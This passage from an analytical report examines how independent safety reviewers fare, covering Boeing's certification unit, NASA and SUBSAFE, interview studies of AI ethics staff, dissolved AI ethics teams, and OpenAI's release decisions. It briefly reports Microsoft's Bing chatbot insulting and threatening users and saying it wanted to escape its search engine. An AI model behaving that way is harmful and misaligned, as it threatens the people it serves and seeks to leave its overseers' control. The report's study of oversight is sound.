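A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that some of the unit's members had known about important problems and not told the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, for instance, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the unit, which the committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international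 panel of aviation regulators had also reported signs of undue pressure.

It is less clear that delegation caused the crashes. An expert committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound overall, and it doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have led to stricter scrutiny. More FAA engineers would not necessarily have caught the problem if Boeing had given them the same incomplete information. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so even reviewers outside a company can be overruled by managers who side with it.

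In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new member of such a unit and allowed members to speak to FAA staff directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work can now face a fine. Boeing also moved the members out of the aircraft programs' reporting lines. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress concluded that Boeing's change made retaliation less likely but still possible, particularly through decisions on salaries and layoffs, which Boeing had not fully separated from the business.

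In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a range of safety violations. It alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had decided didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This allegedly happened between September 2023 and February 2024, well after the new law. The fines are small compared with the price of a single 737, so they probably matter more as a public record than as a deterrent.

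The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing but has taken some of it back. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them for some of these aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. It had already renewed the unit's authorization for three years from June 2025, so Boeing's employees are still certifying parts of its aircraft in 2026.

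The FAA's inspectors and Boeing's employees alternate weeks, so their results could be compared. If the inspectors find many more defects, the employees are probably missing or excusing some. An AI company could make a similar comparison by assigning comparable models or tests to internal and external reviewers in turn.

### Why disasters can't give a failure rate

Disaster investigators can demand emails, question witnesses and reconstruct who knew what, so they can show how a reviewer lost influence in a particular case, which bank statistics can't. But they start with an organization that failed, so they can't show how often organizations with the same structure fail.

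Suppose 90 of 100 organizations have dependent safety reviewers, and every organization has a 10% chance of a disaster whatever its structure. We would expect ten disasters, nine of them in organizations with dependent reviewers. Readers of the inquiries would naturally blame the dependence, even though it made no difference. To learn whether dependence matters, someone would also have to study the 90 organizations that had no disaster.

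Hindsight adds to the problem. Once investigators know that foam destroyed a shuttle, they can easily find the memo that warned about it. They have less reason to look for the hundreds of memos about dangers that never caused harm, though managers at the time had to deal with all of them.

Later success is also weak evidence that a reform worked. The shuttle flew 113 times through Columbia's last mission and lost its crew on two of those flights. It then flew 22 more times without losing a crew. If the risk had stayed the same, there would still have been about a 67% chance of 22 safe flights in a row.

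The Columbia board also studied organizations with good safety records. One was the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE divides authority among a program manager, a technical authority and a safety office, and the program manager can choose only among options that the technical authority finds acceptable. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then, it has lost one, the Scorpion, which the program had not certified. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but the Navy also replaced its older submarines with better ones and tightened its rules on materials and construction, so the division of authority can't explain all of the improvement.

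## Interviews with AI ethics and safety staff

Interviews with AI staff include accounts of launches that never caused public trouble, whereas accident inquiries cover organizations that failed. Most interviewees work on what companies call responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency. Those who assess products before release count as safety reviewers, although few interviewees work on catastrophic risk.

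Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked what helps or hinders responsible AI work inside companies. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted interviews and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, studied whether AI ethics work changes products. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people in China who red-team generative AI or do closely related work.

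| Study | When | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 people from 19 organizations; 21 of the people were in the US | Contacts and referrals |
| Ali and colleagues | About 2022 | 25 people, four of them in machine learning jobs without an ethics focus | Public events, LinkedIn and referrals |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | February–July 2023 | 26 people from eight companies, all in the US | LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups and referrals |
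| Ren and colleagues | Published 2025 | 17 people in China, five of them university researchers | LinkedIn, X, WeChat, Discord and referrals |

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies published from 2019 to August 2025 and is the best guide to the current situation.

### What has changed since 2019

In late 2019, 11 of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did AI ethics or safety work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Deng and colleagues find that companies have since made this work much more formal. Studies from 2023 onward describe dedicated engineers and policy analysts, oversight committees, and risk checks that a product must pass before deployment. Some staff now have performance targets for documenting how a model did in testing.

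Part of this trend may come from researchers talking to different people over time. One study in the review avoids that problem because it used interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

Even so, more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe far fewer staff doing it than building models. Product teams usually set the timetable, which can leave reviewers time for only a superficial check for bias, and managers often push back when a review would delay a launch. The complaint is common, but the count does not measure how serious the problem is at a typical company. Interviewers often ask about obstacles, which makes such complaints more likely to come up.

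### How reviewers lose influence

Reviewers can usually measure a problem but can seldom order anyone to fix it. Ahlawat and colleagues explain that only the fixing might interfere with a launch. One of their interviewees, who had three months to help reduce the harms of a major product before it shipped, said the company's message was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That interviewee and one other recalled that staff had known before release about problems in generative AI products that later made the news.

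Reviewers did win some concessions. The interviewee who was given three months was on a team that wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature an important selling point, but it accepted the reviewers' more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

Daily practice can also diverge from company policy, which sociologists call decoupling. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, who had never consulted the company's fairness team. Siva said that a small team couldn't audit every product, that each team had its own standards, and that ethical problems rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticized Siva's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva was right that a small team can't check everything, which is a reason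 to have a rule for choosing which products it checks.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes something similar at another technology organization. The researchers set out to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI. After sitting in on meetings and interviewing five people, they concluded that the staff's resistance to using such tools at all was the more pressing problem. The study covered only one organization, though the researchers had heard similar stories from colleagues elsewhere.

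Without formal power, reviewers depend on people who like them or owe them a favor. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, called Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting results to it. Such relationships take time to build and are easy to lose. An intern called James had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing, and he couldn't find out what earlier staff had already tried. Reviewers also need a sponsor in senior management. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that sympathetic executives sometimes backed a fix over a product leader's objections. A reviewer whose sponsor leaves may have no one else to ask.

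Interviewees in Ahlawat and colleagues' study also reported that companies treated their work as optional when budgets tightened. Several lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews. At one company, a senior AI ethics employee was laid off, and one interviewee was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer. Technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, and the study doesn't compare ethics teams with others.

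Many reviewers present ethical concerns as something else so that they will be heard. An interviewee called Kate told Ali and colleagues that she rarely mentions "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offers to help them make a better product. Others cite the law. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that one lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives.

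These tactics work, but they narrow what reviewers can raise. A manager on an AI ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fairness fix would significantly hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Another interviewee's team had switched from making AI systems easier to understand to working on legal compliance, and no longer felt it was working for the products' users. Catastrophic risks could be especially hard to present as product quality problems, since a model with a dangerous ability may work well for almost all users.

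### Pressure on testers

The Chinese interviews show how pressure can affect the tests themselves. In 11 of the 17 interviews, Ren and colleagues heard that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, and in four, that it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw is expensive. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. In a test of weather prediction software, the testers got into the underlying system through a weakness the defenders could not fix, and leaders told the testers to stop.

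The testers were often junior as well. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern would need unusual confidence to insist that a company redesign its product.

Moving testers closer to developers has its own drawback. One interviewee pointed out that testers who know how a model was trained look for the flaws that this knowledge suggests, and become less creative. Ren and colleagues still recommend red-teaming throughout development, because early findings are easier to act on. A company could start testing early, give the testers a separate reporting line, and add a few outside testers who know less about how the model was built.

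Separate reviewers often lack basic information. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said the only way to audit a product properly was to collect its outputs with custom scripts, because product teams hadn't given reviewers test access that matched what users would get. Another found that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. These accounts support the concern that separation cuts reviewers off from what builders know, but embedded reviewers had trouble too. The interviewee who described the scripts was on a team embedded in several product teams, each of which gave it a different level of access.

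### What a formal release process adds

Reviewers had more bargaining power where the company required a review before every release. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, product teams at the companies with the most developed processes submitted risk assessments and test results, and specific, named people approved each stage. Teams had to make some fixes before release, while others could wait for a later version. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its best results.

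An organization can introduce a review process by making it optional at first. One interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. By the time leaders made the reviews compulsory, the reviewers had worked out how to run them and the product teams knew what to expect.

A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. Most of these interviewees liked the arrangement, partly because it caught problems that untrained staff would miss.

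This is encouraging, but companies whose leaders already care about ethics may be more likely both to require reviews and to listen to reviewers. A process also doesn't guarantee that reviewers have influence. The interviewee who heard that the findings wouldn't matter worked at a company with well-defined release procedures.

A formal process can also be reduced to whatever an inspector checks. One expert in Ren and colleagues' study tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of four to five thousand banned terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, since regulators would probably go after the worst offender.

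### Whether reviewers should have the final say

Not all reviewers want a veto. Several people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said their job was to provide accurate findings, and that they didn't know enough about the product to settle the trade-offs. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to help its users and be affordable to run. This was the same person who had been told that the findings wouldn't matter, so good treatment is unlikely to explain the view.

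Some reviewers may have talked themselves into accepting a weak position, as Ahlawat and colleagues suggest. But the reviewers' argument is reasonable and resembles the FDA's case for judging a drug's harms and benefits together. It supports giving the decision to someone who weighs both, which a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may not do.

Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference wanted much stronger powers for reviewers. Several of the 13 groups recommended a veto that nobody could overrule, available to people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their enthusiasm isn't surprising. Spreading a veto so widely would block many safe releases. If five bodies each independently blocked 5% of safe releases, together they would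 block about 23%.

### How far to trust the interviews

People who agree to an interview may not be typical of AI ethics and safety staff. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Unhappy staff may be keener to talk, but those with the worst stories may be legally bound to keep quiet, so the bias could run in either direction. Referrals also bias the sample, since people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Ahlawat and colleagues' 26 interviewees came from only eight companies, so readers can learn much less about how companies differ than they might expect from the number of interviews.

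Most of the evidence is American. Deng and colleagues report in one passage that about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, but in another they put it at 38%. Only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia.

The researchers also heard much less from deployment advocates than from reviewers. Some interviewees were product managers, but most of those worked on responsible AI. Ali and colleagues separately asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether their company had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. That fits the complaints about isolation, but with such a small sample, the true share of product managers who have heard of one could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) addresses the shortage of deployment advocates' views with interviews about how product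 managers make ethical decisions on generative AI, including what they personally stand to gain from using it responsibly.

It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to the companies that build the most capable models. The three older studies finished their interviews by July 2023, before the leading developers had published frontier safety frameworks. A team that tests for catastrophic risks may get more attention from executives than a fairness team, or it may have a harder time because the harm hasn't happened yet. Frontier companies also disclose little about how staff can raise concerns. When campaigners launched *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, five of the six companies they targeted had not published theirs.

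None of these interview studies measured whether reviewers' advice led to better decisions, which is their most serious gap. A reviewer who lost an argument may have been wrong. Only two of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review included a controlled experiment. Ahlawat and colleagues call for research on cause and effect. They also suggest that companies that automatically test each product update for bias could start counting now how often an update fails the test and someone approves it anyway.

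## AI ethics boards and review teams that were dissolved or moved

The staff in the interview studies mostly spoke anonymously, so readers can't follow what became of their teams, but several AI ethics boards and review teams have a public history. A few of the closures were close to punishment for honest criticism, while others followed a reorganization or a dispute over who the members should be.

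### Boards of outsiders

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders got a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. Google also agreed to an independent ethics board, which met once, in 2015. Google later relied on company-wide AI Principles instead. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI team. In February 2025, Google removed from the principles its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, but they evidently didn't get terms that would hold afterwards.

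DeepMind appointed a more active group in 2016. Its health division had built Streams, an app that warned doctors about kidney injuries, using the records of about 1.6 million patients of a London hospital trust. After criticism of that data sharing, DeepMind asked an unpaid panel of public figures to examine the division's work. The panel could question staff, read documents, commission audits with a small budget, and publish its findings, but it could not stop a product.

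In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked DeepMind to explain how its health division would make money and to be clearer about its ties to Google. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. It said it had designed the review panel for a British organization and that the panel was unlikely to suit a global one. This explanation makes some sense, and nothing suggests that DeepMind moved the team to get rid of the panel. But patients' main worry had been that Google would gain access to their records, and the panel ended just as that became more likely. Google doesn't appear to have set up a similar panel afterwards.

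Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted about nine days. Google announced it in March 2019, with eight outside members it had chosen. They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and their advice would not bind the company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. On April 4, Google closed the council, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment," and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

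The end of the council shows a difficulty with appointing outsiders. A company that picks people with a wide range of views may lose the board before it starts, but it will get a narrow range if it picks only people its staff like. Google might have avoided some of the trouble by publishing criteria for membership and letting someone else choose the members. Because the council never met, its end doesn't show how Google treats unwelcome advice.

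Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is the clearest case of a company whose AI ethics board ended over a product. Axon set up the board in 2018 with outside experts on policing, technology and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but Axon accepted its 2019 recommendation against putting facial recognition on body cameras.

In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. This project was much bigger than the trial the board had rejected, and nine members resigned. Smith paused the project and said he regretted that they had left before the company could answer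 their questions. Axon later set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

The resignations seem to have achieved more than the members' vote had. But resigning gets attention because it is rare, and it works only once. The remaining members and their successors had to advise a company that had already announced a product against its board's advice. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, the use that the original board had opposed. The technology had improved in six years, so a change of policy could be reasonable, but the original advisers no longer had a role in judging whether their objections still applied.

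### Teams inside Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's Ethical AI team was a research group, so it had no formal say over releases. In late 2020, managers told Timnit Gebru, one of the team's two leaders, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. The managers said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired. In February 2021, Google dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for copying confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been looking for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

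Google kept its AI ethics team but changed who ran it. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that the company put its responsible AI groups under a single executive, Marian Croak, to stabilize them. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes Croak as an accomplished software engineer who was already a vice president at Google. An executive of that rank can probably get a hearing that a researcher can't. But her appointment didn't settle the dispute, which was about whether Google's researchers could publish criticism of a technology the company was building into its products.

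Google had a different group for checking products, the Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai set up in 2018 to apply the AI Principles. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team worked with product and engineering staff and drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice. It was therefore a separate team that depended on cooperation with the people it reviewed.

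Google reorganized this kind of work again in 2024. *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, a central department that deals with abuse of Google's products. The company said the changes would make responsibility clearer and that it was investing more in testing. The announcement did not name the Responsible Innovation team or mention a dispute over any product. One move brought reviewers closer to developers while the other put them in a central department, and either could be sensible for the work involved.

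Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to particular products. It had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 moved most of them to other teams and left about seven. In a meeting recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, an executive said Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team while laying off 10,000 people across the company.

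Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could hurt artists by imitating their styles. Former members told Platformer that Microsoft had begun testing the tool without adopting their proposed safeguards. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool in response to their concerns, and that it had more people working on responsible AI than before, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. Even if staffing had grown, a central office that writes rules doesn't necessarily do what Ethics and Society did, which was to turn general rules into design choices.

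Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most of its members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others joined a team working on AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work. Business Insider had already reported that layoffs had severely depleted the team and that it had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could change anything. The move replaced a weakly separated review team with reviewers embedded in product teams, who probably learned more about the models but lost what independence they had.

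### Meta's automated reviews

Meta had long required specialists to assess new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for harm to privacy, children and society. In 2025, it began to shift this work to an AI system and the product teams themselves. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an immediate decision from the AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. The team itself would confirm that it had met them before launch.

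Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complicated issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Internal documents that NPR obtained showed that the company was also considering automation for more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review organization and told staff that it needed fewer people there because of automation.

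There is a good case for automating some reviews. Product teams make many small changes, and specialists who must read every form have less time for the serious ones. Software also can't be pressured, as a human reviewer can, with a threat to block a promotion or an offer of a better job in the product group. But Meta decides how the software works and can adjust it if it delays too many launches.

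The questionnaire is the weaker part of the plan, because deployment advocates describe the project and their description determines whether a specialist ever sees it. Suppose 100 changes carry a serious risk and the questionnaires identify 80 of them. The other 20 would go through without anyone outside the product team reviewing them, and the specialists, seeing only the flagged cases, could easily believe that the system was working well. This could happen even if the advocates were honest. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises.

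Meta's audits could catch these mistakes if people outside the product teams review a random sample of the automatic approvals from scratch, as engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated a random share of the pollution readings. An audit that checks only whether the software applied its rules correctly would miss them, because the errors would be in the questionnaire answers.

### Google's move of reviewers to global affairs

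In August 2026, Google reorganized DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told employees that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over running it. Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and oversee Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app teams. Pichai wrote that the company had to "accelerate all this work." Neither message mentioned the lab's AI responsibility team. According to Fortune (2026), staff in London were shocked and wondered whether Google was shifting power from their office to its California headquarters.

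Later that month, the press reported that the responsibility team would also leave DeepMind. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) traces the story to Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had seen the internal email announcing the change. About 90 people would join global affairs, the division that handles Google's lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September, as part of the wider reorganization.

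Some members of the team objected. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that they feared losing independence and seeing less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to know what to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products."

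Google's explanation is hard to reconcile with the one it gave in 2024, when it moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind so that they would be near the models. Two years later, it wanted reviewers to be near each other. Both kinds of closeness are useful, and a company can reasonably change which it prioritizes, but Google hasn't publicly explained what went wrong with the earlier arrangement or how the team would keep its access to the models.

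By the definition used here, moving the team from DeepMind to global affairs increases separation. DeepMind's leader is responsible for both building Gemini and getting it to users, while the team's managers in global affairs don't run a model or an app. The staff's complaint about independence makes sense only because global affairs has an interest of its own.

A product manager wants to launch on time, whereas a lobbyist wants lawmakers and the public to trust the company, and usually wants fewer or more convenient rules. Before a launch, a lobbyist's priorities could make global affairs more cautious than DeepMind, because a scandal would damage Google's standing with governments. Trouble is more likely with findings about a whole type of product. A study showing that chatbots make some lonely users worse off would give lawmakers a reason to regulate chatbots, perhaps while Google was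 arguing against a bill to do so. The team's research on psychological effects may therefore be at greater risk than its weapons tests, which most governments want companies to run.

The combination may not be entirely new at Google. *Tom Lue*, an undated Stanford profile of a Google DeepMind vice president, lists legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams among Lue's responsibilities. Combining these jobs has some advantages, since lawyers and policy staff know what regulators require and, as the interviewed reviewers found, executives listen to legal arguments.

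All the published details of the staff's objections come from one newspaper report, and people who object to a move are more likely to post about it than people who don't mind. It is also too early to tell what the move has changed. Outsiders could check whether the team publishes more or less about chatbots' effects on users, and whether Google's reports on new models describe tests the team ran on the final version before launch or only on earlier versions.

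### Which bodies closed after opposing a product

Only the Axon board ended as a direct result of opposing a particular product. Gebru's departure followed a dispute over criticism of a type of model, and Mitchell's departure resulted from Gebru's. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team within about a year of the team's criticism of Bing Image Creator, but it was also laying off thousands of employees who had no part in that criticism. The DeepMind Health reviewers had asked awkward questions about Google shortly before Google took over the product. No public evidence links a dispute over a launch to the end of Google's advisory council or Meta's Responsible AI team, or to Google's moves in 2024 and 2026.

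Timing alone is weak evidence of why a company closed a review team. A team that does its job objects to something every few months, so it will have objected to something recently whenever the company closes it. Stronger evidence would be an executive linking the closure to the objection, or a company keeping its compliant reviewers and removing the difficult ones. The recording from Microsoft comes fairly close to that standard. It suggests that leaders moved the team's members because they wanted speed, but not that they wanted to punish anyone.

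The motive for cutting a safety team's staff may not matter much to users, because the team's ability to find problems suffers equally whether the cause was spite or a routine reorganization. But motive does matter for choosing a remedy. A ban on retaliation might have helped Gebru, but it would not have helped the DeepMind Health reviewers, who needed a guarantee that their panel would move with the product.

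Like the accident inquiries, these cases can't show how often separated reviewers fail, because journalists report when a company dissolves its ethics team but almost never when a team has an ordinary year. OpenAI's safety teams, which have also closed or come under new leadership several times, get far more coverage than review teams at little-known companies. Embedded reviewers are even harder to count, because a company can reassign one engineer without outsiders noticing.

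Companies also reorganize often. Suppose a company dissolves or moves 20% of its teams each year, for reasons unrelated to what they say. After five years, only about a third of its safety teams would still be where they started. To show that safety teams are dissolved or moved unusually often, someone would have to compare them with similar teams in the same companies, such as those working on accessibility or user research, and nobody seems to have done this.

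### Bodies that lasted

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI survived the layoffs that ended Ethics and Society. Microsoft created it in 2019 to write company-wide rules for AI, review uses that could seriously harm people, and help shape new laws. By Microsoft's count, staff had sent the office more than 900 cases by the end of 2023, nearly 300 of them that year. In 2022, for example, the rules led Microsoft to withdraw tools that claimed to detect people's emotions from their faces.

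The office belongs to Microsoft's legal and external affairs department, which also lobbies governments. Google's responsibility team is now in a similar position, so its move to global affairs doesn't necessarily mean it will gradually disappear. Microsoft's office may have survived because its work is part of the company's procedures. Product teams must follow its rules and send it sensitive cases, so if it closed, someone else would have to take over that work. Ethics and Society mostly offered help, and product teams could carry on without it.

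The survival of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI doesn't prove that it has influence, since an office that never obstructed a product would also survive. The office already existed when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot in February 2023 that soon insulted and threatened some users. The office's most difficult cases can go to senior executives, including some responsible for products.

Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger legal protection. Since 2020, the board has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and added $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a separate company that employs the board's staff. Meta helped choose the first members, but it can't dismiss members over decisions it dislikes.

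| Body | Funding | Legal form | Strongest power | How the company could end or bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health reviewers | Small budget from DeepMind, with unpaid members | Panel appointed by the company | Publishing findings | Move the product elsewhere |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Panel appointed by the company | Publishing advice, or resigning | Announce a product against its advice |
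| Google's AI responsibility team | Google | Part of the company | Testing models and giving advice | Move or reduce the team |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Microsoft | Part of the company | Setting rules that product teams must follow | Overrule or reorganize it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Irrevocable trust, funded by Meta | Separate company owned by the trust | Binding decisions on individual posts | Withhold information or stop adding money |

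The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta only on individual posts. The board can also recommend wider policy changes, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but can refuse. In 2021, the board upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but objected to making it indefinite, and Meta then limited it to two years. The board says Meta has carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations, though Meta was probably willing to make some of those changes anyway.

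The Oversight Board's legal independence hasn't guaranteed it information from Meta. In the Trump case, the board asked Meta 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. Later that year, the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a program that gave prominent users special treatment. Meta can also act without consulting the board. In January 2025, it ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and in April the board criticized it for making the changes hastily. The Axon board had faced much the same problem, but the Oversight Board still had its money, staff and caseload afterwards.

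The board does not decide whether Meta may release an AI model, and its work is easier to do from outside the company than a model review would be. A member can read a disputed post in a minute and judge it against published rules, but nobody can assess an unreleased model that way. An AI company could copy the trust for $280 million, which is small next to what the largest developers spend on computing. It would also have to give the trust's reviewers a contractual right to test each model and see the company's own results before launch, because Meta's example suggests that a company will not always provide what independent reviewers ask for.

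## OpenAI's safety structures and the releases decided under them

OpenAI has changed its safety structure so often that we can compare several arrangements within one company. Since 2022, it has shared a review board with Microsoft, opened and closed several safety teams, given a board committee the power to delay launches, and put its safety staff under a research executive. Outsiders know something about at least one release decision from each period. Comparing these arrangements avoids some of the differences between companies such as Google and Axon, but OpenAI is much larger in 2026 than it was in 2022, and its models are much more capable.

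The evidence is also uneven. For some decisions there is a statement from OpenAI or Microsoft, and for others only court testimony or accounts from unnamed employees.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. A Microsoft spokesperson first told the *New York Times* that GPT-4 was not involved, but after the *New Yorker* published its article, the company confirmed that it was.

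It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leaders did not hear about the test at the time, but someone at the company must have known of the plan, because they advised against it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. OpenAI's lead counsel disputes the allegations, according to Windows Central. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in 2023.

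The test may have produced a warning that nobody used. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier, and that one had complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 about its disturbing replies. It isn't certain that these users were part of the GPT-4 test. If they were, reviewers who knew about the test could have asked for its results before the worldwide launch.

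The Deployment Safety Board could review only what someone submitted to it. Microsoft had its own access to the model and a commercial reason to try it, so it could go ahead without first convincing the board. A veto is much stronger if the reviewers also control whether the model can run, for example by holding a key that the product team needs.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than any other reviewer discussed here, because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman on November 17. Fortune (2025) attributes the decision to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly on safety. Altman returned within a week, after a mass employee revolt, and McCauley and another director who had voted to remove him left the board.

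McCauley explained the decision in a recorded deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. She said the board depended on the company's leaders to keep it informed and had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

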